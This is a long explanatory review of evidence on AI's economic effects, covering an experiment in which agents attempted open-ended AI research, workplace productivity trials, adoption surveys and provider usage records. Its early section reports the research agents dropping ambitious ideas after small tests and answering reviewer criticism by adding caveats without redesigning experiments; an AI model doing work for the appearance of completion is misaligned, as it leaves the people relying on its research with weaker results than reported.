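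The next experiment addressed recursive self-improvement, on which many dramatic forecasts depend. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, obtained the research questions behind two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so an agent could not look up the answers. For each question, the team gave an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, separate credits for experiments and full access to the web. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

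Both reviewers rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible ideas, much like those the human researchers first tried. But they dropped the ambitious ones after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, and got weak negative results. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent and with papers over the page limit.

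The engineering went much better. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. They did not get stuck in errors they could not resolve, although nine of the eleven collaborators who answered this question in a survey before the test had expected them to.

The team repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own software and found most of the same faults. The new agent did find real data to work with, but it used up its entire budget in just over two days.

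Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Nobody gave a human researcher the same six days, so the experiment can't show how a person would have done. The agents also had to submit a paper, which may have pushed them towards reporting a negative result when they had found nothing better. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that self-improvement will soon lead to runaway superintelligence, and they released much of the evidence so that others could check their interpretation. The reviewers' criticisms are specific enough that bias alone is unlikely to explain two such low scores.

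The implications for the pace of AI depend on how much of AI research is open-ended. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), argue that if many bottlenecks remain, even a hundredfold speed-up of the parts that agents can do would bring only a small speed-up overall. Under the weak-link formula from the previous section, whether the overall speed-up is small depends on the share of the work that agents can do, which nobody has measured well. If agents can do half of the work, speeding up that half a hundredfold makes research about twice as fast. If they can do 95 percent, research becomes almost 17 times as fast.

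### How much old failures tell us

Believers in rapid change can correctly reply that many of these failures involve a different technology. Epic's first sepsis tool was a form of logistic regression, a statistical method that long predates language models, so its errors are almost no evidence of what an agent will be able to do in 2028. This objection follows from Narayanan and Kapoor's own distinction. But replacing the old software with a language model would not remove the problems with predicting people's lives. HireVue, a hiring platform, trains its scoring models on people whom a company has already hired, so a more powerful model would still lack data on how the rejected applicants would have performed.

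Another reply is that AI often passes a test a year or so after failing it. The CRUX team's own work gives this some support. Kirgis and colleagues note that agents can now reproduce published research far better than they could two years ago, and their collaborators' pessimism about engineering proved wrong. AI also proved famous mathematical conjectures in 2026, so it is risky to treat any current failure as permanent. The models in the research experiment are no longer the best available, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat it regularly with newer ones.

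A single failed test is therefore poor evidence of what AI will be able to do next year. The reliability results are harder to dismiss because they cover two years in which accuracy rose quickly but consistency did not. Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that a machine can check and its performance on open-ended ones. That gap could close suddenly if AI became a good judge of research, because companies could then use its judgments to train agents. In the CRUX experiment, the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But both papers were bad, so it is unclear whether the reviewer can recognise good work or simply rejects everything.

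Exaggerated advertising is even weaker evidence. When a company oversells its hiring software, we learn something about its marketing and customers, but not how fast the underlying technology is improving. Audits are more useful for judging the size of AI's effects, because they can show that a widely used product has done little good.

### From snake oil to normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's broader thesis, that even powerful AI will change society slowly, doesn't depend on products failing. Their book *AI Snake Oil* was about AI's present and near-term effects, while their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" is about the coming decades. They have since renamed their newsletter, previously also called AI Snake Oil, after the essay.

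Audrey Watters, who writes about education technology, objects to this move in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk she gave on November 23 (Watters, 2026). She asks what changed between the two works. She denies that AI now works as advertised, and suggests that people may have become used to the false claims. She also thinks the word "normal" makes AI sound like one more step in inevitable progress. She draws on the historian David Noble, who studied how corporate and military interests shaped factory automation in the United States, to argue that people should treat technology as a question of power and remember that they can refuse it.

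Watters concedes that her reading may be ungenerous, and in places it is. The book never called all AI snake oil, and the essay rejects the idea that technology determines its own future. Her flat denial that AI works is also hard to reconcile with agents that can run hundreds of experiments without help. But she does disagree with Kapoor and colleagues about refusing AI. They cite resistance to self-driving cars and bans on AI legal advice as examples of people blocking useful progress, while she wants people to feel free to say no. If many people refused, AI would spread more slowly however well it worked.

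## What controlled experiments show about AI at work

An audit can show that a product works without showing whether it helps people get more done. Researchers can test this by comparing workers who have the tool with workers who don't, but the comparison is fair only if both groups would otherwise have done equally well, and often they wouldn't have. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that the early users of AI coding tools at one software company were submitting far more work than their colleagues even before they adopted the tools. A simple comparison would have attributed that existing difference to the tools.

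Random assignment removes this problem. If a coin flip decides who gets the tool, the two groups will on average be alike in skill, motivation and everything else, including things nobody measured. Any later difference too large to be chance must then come from the tool. The method works for patients as well as workers, as in a Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography with about 106,000 women.

When a company won't leave the decision to chance, economists look for a *quasi-experiment*, in which workers start using the tool at different times. They then calculate:

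effect of the tool = change in output among workers who got it − change in output among other workers in the same months

If output rises by 20 percent in the group with the tool and 5 percent in the group without it, the estimated effect is 15 percentage points. This estimate is right only if output in both groups would have changed by the same percentage without the tool, which nobody can check directly.

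Tools usually spread between colleagues, and even a perfect trial interferes with that if it hands out licences at random. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied engineers at Microsoft who could all try a new coding agent. An engineer's odds of trying it were about three times as high when more than a quarter of the people under the same senior manager had recently used it as when none had.

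A trial inside one company also can't show what happens to its competitors. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of the research, Imas (2026) describes seven field experiments on different uses of AI. Customer-service chatbots raised sales by 16 percent, and AI-written product descriptions raised them by 2 percent. Some of those customers might otherwise have bought from another seller, in which case the economy gained less than these figures suggest.

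### Faster work on well-defined tasks

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), one of the most influential workplace studies, is a quasi-experiment that followed 5,172 customer-support workers at a large business software company. The company introduced an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to different workers at different times. The assistant read each customer chat and suggested replies, which the worker could edit or ignore.

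Workers with the assistant resolved 15 percent more issues per hour. Less skilled and less experienced workers resolved 30 percent more, while the best workers became only slightly faster and the quality of their chats fell a little. With the assistant, someone two months into the job did as well as someone with more than six months' experience and no assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that when the assistant broke down, workers who had used it still did better than they had before its introduction, apparently because they had learned from it.

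This is one of the two studies Acemoglu used to estimate cost savings, and its result is fairly typical. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the research and found productivity gains of 20 to 60 percent in controlled trials, 15 to 30 percent in field experiments at real workplaces, and generally less in natural experiments, where researchers study a rollout they did not arrange. The gains tend to shrink as conditions get closer to ordinary work.

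More than 70 percent of the experiments in the review test simple, well-defined tasks. The reviewers call a task complex if it scores highly on at least three of four measures: how much knowledge it requires, how unclear its goal is, how much it depends on other tasks, and how much context it needs. Much professional work is complex in this sense, so the average gain may not apply to it.

AI can also make work worse when people use it for tasks it can't do well. Imas describes a trial with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. On tasks within the model's abilities, consultants with GPT-4 finished 25 percent faster than those without it, and reviewers rated their work 40 percent higher. But they did 19 percentage points worse on a task beyond the model's abilities, apparently because they trusted its confident wrong answers.

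### The programmers who became slower

Programming has been studied in more experiments than most occupations, and the early results were good. Imas reports on three randomised trials with nearly 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers with an AI coding assistant completed 26 percent more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. But the success rate of attempts to build working software from the code fell by 5.5 percentage points, so the extra output was partly trial and error.

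METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, got a very different result in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

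Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. Instead, AI increased it by 19 percent, so a task that would have taken two hours took about two hours and 23 minutes. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20 percent. Experts in economics predicted a 39 percent saving, and experts in machine learning predicted 38 percent.

Sixteen people is a small sample, and the true slowdown could plausibly have been from 2 to 39 percent. Becker and colleagues also chose an unusually hard setting for AI, with large, mature projects, very high standards for new code, and programmers who knew the code extremely well. They warn against applying the result to other kinds of work or to later models. The programmers' mistake about their own speed is more widely relevant, because many estimates of AI's benefits come from asking people how much time it saves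 them.

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers who had taken part in the first experiment finished tasks 18 percent faster with AI this time, and the 47 new recruits finished 4 percent faster. Both estimates are too uncertain to rule out zero effect.

METR considers even these figures unreliable, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though a cut in the study's pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also contributed. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to risk doing without AI, and one participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR thinks the true speed-up is likely to be larger, since people probably avoided the tasks on which AI helps most.

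AI may also hinder learning. Imas describes an experiment in which 52 software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI did not finish faster by a statistically significant margin, and they scored 50 percent on a later quiz, compared with 67 percent for those without it.

### Trials of agents

Agents may change a worker's job from doing a task to supervising it. The strongest randomised evidence comes from *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which studied 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats at the Chinese company Alibaba. For 17 days, an agent handled standard requests for 302 of the workers, who supervised it and took over when it ran into problems. These workers still handled all other chats themselves. The rest worked without the agent.

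The AI agent made chats shorter, and customers were about as likely as before to come back with the same problem. But they gave substantially lower ratings to the kinds of chat the agent could handle. Human help preserved quality when the agent had run into a technical problem it couldn't solve. Human help worked less well when an algorithm brought in a worker because the customer was already angry, partly because workers put less effort into those chats and sent fewer messages. Pay may be part of the reason, since the quality bonus seems to have applied only to chats the agent could not handle.

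The supervisors also gave more attention to their other chats, leaving them less often and for less time. Across all chats, service became significantly faster and quality hardly changed. However, the agent was eligible for less than 10 percent of chats, so the trial doesn't show what would happen if it handled most of them.

Two studies of coding agents are larger and more recent, but neither is randomised. Murphy-Hill and colleagues followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026 and estimate that those who adopted agents merged 24 percent more pull requests than they otherwise would have. These engineers had been able to use older AI tools for years, so the estimate covers only the extra benefit of agents, and the total benefit of AI could be higher.

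He and colleagues studied a business software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Their data cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Almost nothing changed when the officer announced the target. A developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI and kept rising with practice. By the tenth month, the company had nearly doubled its output per engineer.

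After adjusting for changes that affected the whole company in a given month, He and colleagues find that AI raised its users' output to about 1.5 times the earlier level. Developers knew that management was counting pull requests, which gave them a reason to split their work into smaller ones, but the average pull request got larger. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. The company was unusually favourable to AI and put no limit on spending, so its gain is probably near the top of what companies achieved at the time. Even this company gained little in the older parts of its code.

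### From a faster task to a more productive firm

AI may help with only some of an office worker's tasks. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) ran a six-month trial with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. A randomly chosen half received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can summarise emails and meetings and draft documents.

How much workers with access to Copilot used it depended heavily on their employer. At one firm they used it in an average of 6 percent of weeks, and at another in 75 percent. A worker's firm predicted use better than their industry or earlier habits did. Dillon and colleagues could not observe the reason, but they suggest that training and management may have mattered.

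Workers with access spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email. Those who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours, a fall of 31 percent. Dillon and colleagues could not get the second figure by simply looking at regular users, who had chosen to use it. In essence, they divided the effect of access by the rise in the share of regular users that access caused, which must have been about 36 percentage points:

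1.3 hours / 0.36 = 3.6 hours

The calculation assumes that people who used Copilot only occasionally saved no time. If they saved some, the estimate for regular users is too high.

Time in meetings did not change. Workers can change how they handle email on their own, but they need their colleagues' cooperation to shorten meetings. Microsoft's *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) also suggests that automatic summaries make meetings easier to skip but more useful, so some firms may hold more of them. Workers didn't write noticeably more documents with the hours they saved on email, although they may have used the time for something that Microsoft's software does not record.

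An example with partly invented numbers shows how much smaller a firm's gain from AI can be than the gain on a single task. Suppose AI saves 25 percent of the time on tasks that take up eight hours of a 40-hour week, which frees two hours. If workers use those two hours as productively as the rest of the week, output rises by 40/38 − 1, or 5.3 percent. Each row of the table adds another complication.

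| Complication | Useful time gained per worker each week | Rise in the firm's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 hours | 5.3 percent |
| Checking the AI's work takes half an hour | 1.5 hours | 3.9 percent |
| Workers put only half of the remaining time into extra work | 45 minutes | 1.9 percent |
| Only 37 percent of staff use the tool, as in a typical week late in the Copilot trial | 17 minutes | 0.7 percent |

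The next person in the process can limit the gain too. If a team's programmers write 100 changes a week and its reviewers can check 120, AI that doubles the programmers' output raises the team's output by only 20 percent. At the company with the doubling target, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The company got past this limit because software took over much of the reviewing and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. It did not have to undo more changes than before, so there is no sign yet that quality suffered, but some software faults take years to appear.

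#### Speed and value

People also change which tasks they do when AI speeds up some of them. METR (2026) distinguishes between the speedup on the tasks a person did before AI, the speedup on the tasks they choose with it, and the increase in the value they produce. Under simplifying assumptions, the increase in value lies between the two speedups.

Suppose AI lets a researcher finish her usual 40 hours of work in 32. She spends the eight hours she saved using AI to build charts that would have taken 40 hours by hand. She now does her old tasks 1.25 times as fast. The old tasks and the charts together would have taken 80 hours without AI and now take 40, so she may feel twice as productive. But she never thought the charts were worth 40 hours of her time, so the value of her work has less than doubled.

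In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent said AI had made them three times as fast, but median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the programmers who had misjudged their speed, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

### Why experiments may understate the effect

The tools in these experiments are old by the time the results are published. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied an assistant built on GPT-3, and the Copilot trial ended in October 2024. Alibaba's trial took place in August 2024, but Wang and colleagues did not report it until May 2026. Alibaba gave the agent to all its workers the day after the trial ended. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) surveys the main productivity studies and notes that they all tested tools that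 complete text or hold a conversation, rather than agents.

Newer models do not automatically bring larger gains, though. He and colleagues found no clear jump in the benefit to AI users after any of three major model releases, although their records don't show which model each developer was using. Practice seems to have mattered more. A trial that covered only the first effect of adoption at that company would have measured a 12 percent gain and missed most of the eventual increase.

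Most trials also give people a new tool without changing the organisation around them. In the Copilot trial, the median worker had only one close colleague with access, so teams had little reason to reorganise. These trials resemble the factories that replaced the steam engine with one electric motor and left the rest of the factory unchanged.

Two experiments with small businesses suggest how much reorganisation might add. Imas describes one in which some of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs received a business adviser based on GPT-4. The adviser had no significant effect on average revenue or profit. Businesses that had been doing well improved by about 15 percent, while weaker ones did 8 to 10 percent worse.

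In the other, *Mapping AI into Production*, researchers worked with 515 fast-growing start-ups and showed some of them how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. The start-ups shown these examples found 44 percent more uses for AI, completed 12 percent more tasks and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the rest, without wanting to hire more people. The largest revenue gains went to the most successful tenth of firms, so a typical start-up gained much less than the average. Start-ups can also reorganise far more easily than a bank or a hospital. The result supports the gradualist claim that companies have to work out how to use AI before they benefit from it. But the researchers gave these start-ups only information, which can spread much faster than companies can build new factories.

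## How widely and how deeply AI is used

Researchers use surveys and the records of companies that sell AI, rather than experiments, to measure how many people choose to use AI and how much of their work they use it for.

The survey results look contradictory. The Census Bureau's latest figure for the share of US businesses using AI is 25.0 percent, though the share is above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). In May 2026, 45 percent of American workers said they used generative AI for their jobs (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) gives 53 percent for the third quarter, but this includes people who use AI at work only a few times a year, and only 16 percent use it daily. Executives' answers to a Federal Reserve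 Bank of Atlanta survey in November 2025 implied that 78 percent of the workforce was at firms that had adopted AI (Allen, 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*). Yet in McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, only 37 percent of companies report that AI has had any effect on their operating profit, a share that has stayed flat.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
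| Census Bureau, November 2026 | Businesses of all sizes | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 25 percent of businesses |
| Bick and colleagues, May 2026 | Workers aged 18 to 64 | Generative AI for their job | 45 percent of workers |
| Gallup, third quarter of 2026 | Employees | AI at work at least a few times a year | 53 percent of employees |
| Gallup, third quarter of 2026 | Employees | AI at work every day | 16 percent of employees |
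| Atlanta Fed, November 2025 | Senior executives | The firm has adopted AI | Firms with 78 percent of workers |
| McKinsey, 2026 | Companies | Any effect of AI on operating profit | 37 percent of companies |

### Why the surveys disagree

Part of the difference arises because some surveys count firms and others count workers. Imagine 100 shops with five employees each and one company with 500. If only the company uses AI, 1 percent of firms use it, but 50 percent of workers are employed by a firm that does. Allen's figures show a similar imbalance in the US, where firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 percent of firms and employ 56 percent of workers, and large firms are the heaviest users of AI.

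Allen thinks the surveys disagree probably mainly because of such differences in who is sampled. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that the Census Bureau's figure for the winter of 2025–26 rises from 18 percent when every firm counts equally to 32 percent when the same answers are weighted by employment. That closes 14 points of a 60-point gap with the Atlanta Fed's survey, so most of the gap must have other causes.

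Survey estimates of AI use depend heavily on how the question is worded. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that this wording was meant to leave out simple tasks like drafting emails. When the Bureau began asking about AI "in any business function", the national figure rose from about 10 percent to more than 17 percent. The new wording alone more than doubled reported adoption in manufacturing.

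Survey results also depend on who answers. About one in ten people who fill in the Census form say they don't know whether their business uses AI. Senior executives are better informed, but Allen notes that they may feel pressure to say they are using AI to become more efficient. Managers may also not know whether their staff use AI. Bonney and colleagues found that workers used AI at 23 percent of firms, more than the 18 percent that used it in a business function.

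The workers' answers are more useful than the count of firms for judging AI's effect on the economy, because a firm with two employees adds very little to national output. How often workers use AI is more useful still. Allen reports that Gallup found 8 percent of workers using AI daily in mid-2025. Daily use has doubled in the little more than a year since, but five out of six employees still don't use AI every day.

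### How fast businesses are adopting AI

The Census Bureau has asked businesses about AI every two weeks since September 2023, when 3.7 percent said they used it (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart showing that AI use at large companies had slipped from about 14 percent to 12 percent, and some readers thought growth had stopped.

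Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, redrew the chart a year later. Under the broader question, use at companies with at least 250 employees had risen from around 30 percent in February 2026 to 40.7 percent in October, and use at businesses with one to four employees had reached 23.3 percent. A dip of a couple of points over one summer had not predicted the following year's trend.

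The Bureau changed its question again in October 2026. Because of an executive order, it now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called artificial intelligence, and it gives a longer list of examples. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the Census results by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows 24.6 percent of businesses using AI in the last survey with the old wording, and 24.2 and then 25.0 percent in the next two. The new name seems to have made little difference, although the latest figure isn't strictly comparable with earlier ones.

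The best available measure of speed comes from the eleven months between the two changes of wording, when the share of businesses using AI rose from 17.3 to 24.6 percent. If adoption follows a logistic curve and every business eventually uses AI, this implies a speed, *r*, of about 0.5 a year. Half of US businesses would then use AI by around the start of 2029, and 90 percent by mid-2033. American factories took ten years to go from 25 to 53 percent electric power, measured as a share of horsepower rather than of firms. The AI projection could easily be wrong, since the share of businesses that eventually use AI may be well below 100 percent. So far, though, according to Lichtenberg, actual use is 2.3 percentage points above what firms predicted six months earlier.

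### The comparison with the computer and the internet

Bick, Blandin and Deming earlier compared generative AI with the personal computer and the internet. They modelled their questions about AI on ones the US government asked about computers between 1984 and 2003, so that the answers would be comparable. Drawing on that work, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) write in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that the internet took around five years to reach the level of adoption that AI reached in two. The first mass-market personal computer went on sale in 1981, and most American homes did not have a computer until 20 years later.

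Adoption has kept growing since the comparison first appeared. The share of workers who use generative AI for their jobs rose from 33 percent in August 2024 to 45 percent in May 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). In May 2026, 62 percent of adults under 65 used it either at work or outside work.

The comparison is a fair measure of how many people have started using each technology, but a weaker measure of how much their lives have changed. AI also had a head start because many people already had the computers and internet access it relies on, which had taken longer to spread. Appel and colleagues list this existing digital infrastructure among the reasons for AI's speed.

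Gradualists object that people spend very little of their time using AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a range of 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours for August 2024. Newer surveys by Bick and colleagues do little to weaken this objection. The average user's hours with AI at work have been flat since late 2024, when the surveys' comparable figures begin. If the number of users is all that has grown since August 2024, the range would now be about 0.7 to 4.8 percent.

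Executives use AI at a similar rate. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two thirds regularly used AI, but they averaged 1.5 hours a week, or just under 4 percent of a 40-hour week.

But a flat average can hide deeper use, because newcomers pull it down. Suppose nine people each use AI for five hours a week. A year later they each use it for six hours, and three beginners have joined them who use it for two. The average is still five hours, even though all nine original users use AI more and total use has risen by a third. From Bick and colleagues' averages alone, we can't tell whether something like this has happened or nobody has deepened their use.

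The share of working hours spent using AI is also becoming a worse measure as agents improve. If a programmer spends five minutes giving an agent instructions and then goes to a meeting while it works for three hours, only the five minutes count as AI use. The measure is reasonable for how much people used chatbots in 2024, but it will increasingly understate how much work AI does.

### Wide but shallow

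Bick and colleagues have more evidence than most researchers on how deeply workers use AI, because they ask about tasks. They show each worker the ten most important tasks in his or her occupation, then ask which ones the worker does and which of those generative AI regularly helps with. Each quarterly survey covers about 5,000 people.

Researchers call the adoption of generative AI "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20 percent of workers use it, but only about one occupation in six has a rate above 70 percent, and no single task has a rate that high. Use is highest among computer scientists (87 percent) and information security analysts (85 percent). About 80 percent of chief executives use it, compared with 14 percent of janitors and 8 percent of receptionists.

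These data supply something that the models of AI's economic effect had to guess. Bick and colleagues write the gain in output as:

gain = sum over all tasks of (the task's share of work × the share of workers who use AI for it × the productivity gain when they do)

Their distribution of adoption rates implies that the middle term averages roughly 20 percent. If AI made people 15 percent more productive at those tasks, as it did in customer support, output per worker would be about 3 percent higher. Acemoglu assumed that AI would affect only 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years. The two shares aren't quite comparable, because the 20 percent includes light use, such as regularly asking a chatbot to polish one paragraph of a long report. For the same reason, 3 percent is probably too high for the gain so far. But it is hard to believe that AI will reach fewer than one task in twenty by the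 early 2030s.

#### Who uses it

Exposure scores, which estimate how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up, are a mediocre guide to who uses it. The best scores explain about half of the differences in use between occupations. Based on one widely used score, 54 percent of receptionists would be expected to use generative AI, seven times the actual share. For customer service representatives, the predicted share is 61 percent and the actual share is 30 percent. Bick and colleagues suggest that rules about confidential data, fixed procedures and limited technical skills reduce use in these jobs. In occupations that use AI more than predicted, people tend to decide for themselves how to work.

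Whether someone uses AI at work depends even more on the individual than on the occupation. Two people with the same job title and duties often differ completely in their use of it. The task someone is doing explains only 11 percent of the variation in whether they use AI for it. Adding who the person is raises that to 44 percent, and age, sex, race and education account for very little of the increase.

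One explanation is that people have to learn to use AI only once and can then apply that skill to other tasks. Bick and colleagues found that workers who had used AI six months earlier now used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in similar jobs. But keen people start early, so this could reflect enthusiasm rather than learning. The researchers therefore looked at workers whose *other* tasks happened to be ones for which AI is popular, and found that they were more likely to use it for a given task too. When the share of a worker's other tasks done with AI rose by 10 percentage points, the chance of using it for a given task rose by about 5 to 7 points.

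This test isn't conclusive, since people who like AI may also move into work that suits it. But if the learning effect is real, use will deepen for years even without better models, as today's beginners gain experience. That would support the gradualists' account of how technology spreads, but it would also make the shallow use in current surveys a poor guide to how deeply people will eventually use AI.

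#### What companies spend

Companies use AI much as their workers do. Bonney and colleagues found that 57 percent of firms that use AI use it in three or fewer business functions, most often in sales and marketing.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 financial executives around the end of 2025 and also found that adoption is widespread but shallow. The median firm with fewer than 500 employees planned to spend $12,500 on AI in 2026, and the median larger firm $300,000. This comes to $357 per employee a year at small firms and $258 at large ones, both less than a dollar a day. Most of the money goes to subscriptions, services and training.

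Firms can easily start or stop renting AI this way. A firm that has bought only subscriptions has probably not redesigned much of its work.

More than 40 percent of firms had not invested in AI in 2025. In an earlier version of the paper, Baslandze and colleagues reported that 42 percent gave the immaturity of the technology as a reason, and 36 percent said their workforce was not yet trained to use it. Privacy was another common concern. These obstacles would disappear at different speeds. An executive who thinks AI is immature could change their mind within weeks of a better model's release, but the staff would still need training unless the model was so easy to use that they could do without it.

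The survey also contains a puzzle about productivity. Executives estimated on average that AI had raised their firm's labour productivity by 1.8 percent in 2025. They also estimated AI's effect on revenue and on the number of employees, which allows a second calculation:

implied productivity gain ≈ change in revenue due to AI − change in employment due to AI

By this method the gain was only about 0.6 percent. Baslandze and colleagues think that the revenue is probably still to come, and that some improvements in quality don't show up in sales. This is plausible, because a finance department can close its books two days sooner without the firm selling anything more. But the programmers in METR's first experiment believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, and executives have even less evidence for judging a whole firm. The executives expected the implied gain to rise to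 1.6 percent at small firms and 2.4 percent at large ones in 2026.

Nine in ten respondents to Yotzov and colleagues' survey said AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. On average, respondents expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. Both surveys are a year old, and the McKinsey figure is the best sign that not much has changed since.

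A stricter test is whether a company considers AI important enough to describe in its annual report to investors, where false statements are illegal. For *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate each report on a five-point scale, from no sign of AI use to AI at the core of the business. In 2025, 11 percent of the companies had integrated AI deeply, and another 10 percent used it in production with financial results in mind. The combined share was 21 percent, up from 5 percent in 2022. Technology companies account for two thirds of the deep integration, so it is still rare in other sectors. Annual reports leave out uses that managers consider too minor to mention, and their yearly schedule means they will be late to show any sudden change.

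### What the providers' records show

AI companies can see what people do with their products without having to ask. *How Organizations Use AI*, by Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), is the most detailed study of businesses. It examines ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to organisations, from January 2024 to March 2026. The researchers work for OpenAI or were paid contractors for it.

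The main measure is the number of tokens, the word fragments that make up a model's answers. Between June 2025 and March 2026, the total for all customers grew sevenfold. Among organisations that were already customers in June 2025, it grew about fourfold. These organisations therefore account for about half of the growth. If the total started at 1, it rose by 6, and they contributed about 3 of that.

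This is strong evidence against the idea that companies buy AI, try it and lose interest. Token use could grow while hours per user stayed flat because people may get far more text out of each hour, and more employees at each organisation may be using the product. Growth in tokens can also exaggerate growth in useful work, because newer models may write longer answers. Use accelerated at the same time in early 2026 among old and new customers, which suggests that the product or the market had changed, in addition to customers gaining experience.

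The growth did not come mainly from programmers. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, produced only a small part of the tokens in this period, and engineers and technical staff made up about 11 percent of weekly users at the average organisation. More than half of active users wrote documents with ChatGPT in a given week, and many also used it for research, planning, legal questions or finance. Junior employees sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same firm.

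The customers are not typical firms, however. Among listed US companies, the median customer had 2,934 employees, while the median company without an account had 424. Customers had also invested more in research, software and organisation before becoming customers. Chatterji and colleagues see this as a sign that AI depends on complementary investment, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. If so, other firms, which have invested less, may not see the same growth.

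Anthropic publishes similar data on Claude. In the September 2025 edition of its index, Appel and colleagues found that coding made up 36 percent of use on the Claude website. The share of conversations in which people handed over a whole task, with little back-and-forth, rose from 27 to 39 percent in eight months. Among businesses that connect their own software to Claude, 77 percent of use involved this kind of automation or something close to it, compared with about half on the website. This is another reason to expect surveys of working hours to miss some AI use, since such use doesn't require an employee at a screen.

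The index also shows that adoption is uneven between countries. Per working-age person, Israel used Claude seven times as much as the world average, India about a quarter as much, and Nigeria a fifth. These figures cover one company's product, and people in some countries may prefer another.

Researchers often use chat records from AI providers to estimate which occupations AI is affecting. These records are good evidence of how fast use is growing, but weak evidence of whose work is changing. Bick and colleagues compared their own survey with records from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, and no two of the four sources agreed closely on which tasks people use AI for. The software that classifies conversations usually has no information about the user's job, so it assigns generic labels. It classified more than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations as editing written materials, a task that belongs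 to the occupations of only 2.4 percent of workers. A lawyer revising a contract and a nurse tidying up a handover note would both look like editors.

### Accounts and revenue

Some of the most striking numbers on how fast AI spreads come from company announcements. Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in September 2026, and Mark Zuckerberg said on October 21 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half, as CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*. Few products have spread so fast. But 10 million is under 3 percent of the two countries' population, Meta could advertise Muse to the enormous audience it already had, and setting up an account takes only a moment. Vinsel remarks in *How to Think About Technology* that when people buy something that doesn't work for them, they put it in the garage and forget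 about it. People can abandon accounts too, so the number still using Muse a year later would be a better measure of its spread.

Revenue is better evidence, because customers rarely keep paying for something they don't use. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Selling far below cost doesn't seem to explain this growth, since the company's operating loss was only about 3 percent of its revenue.

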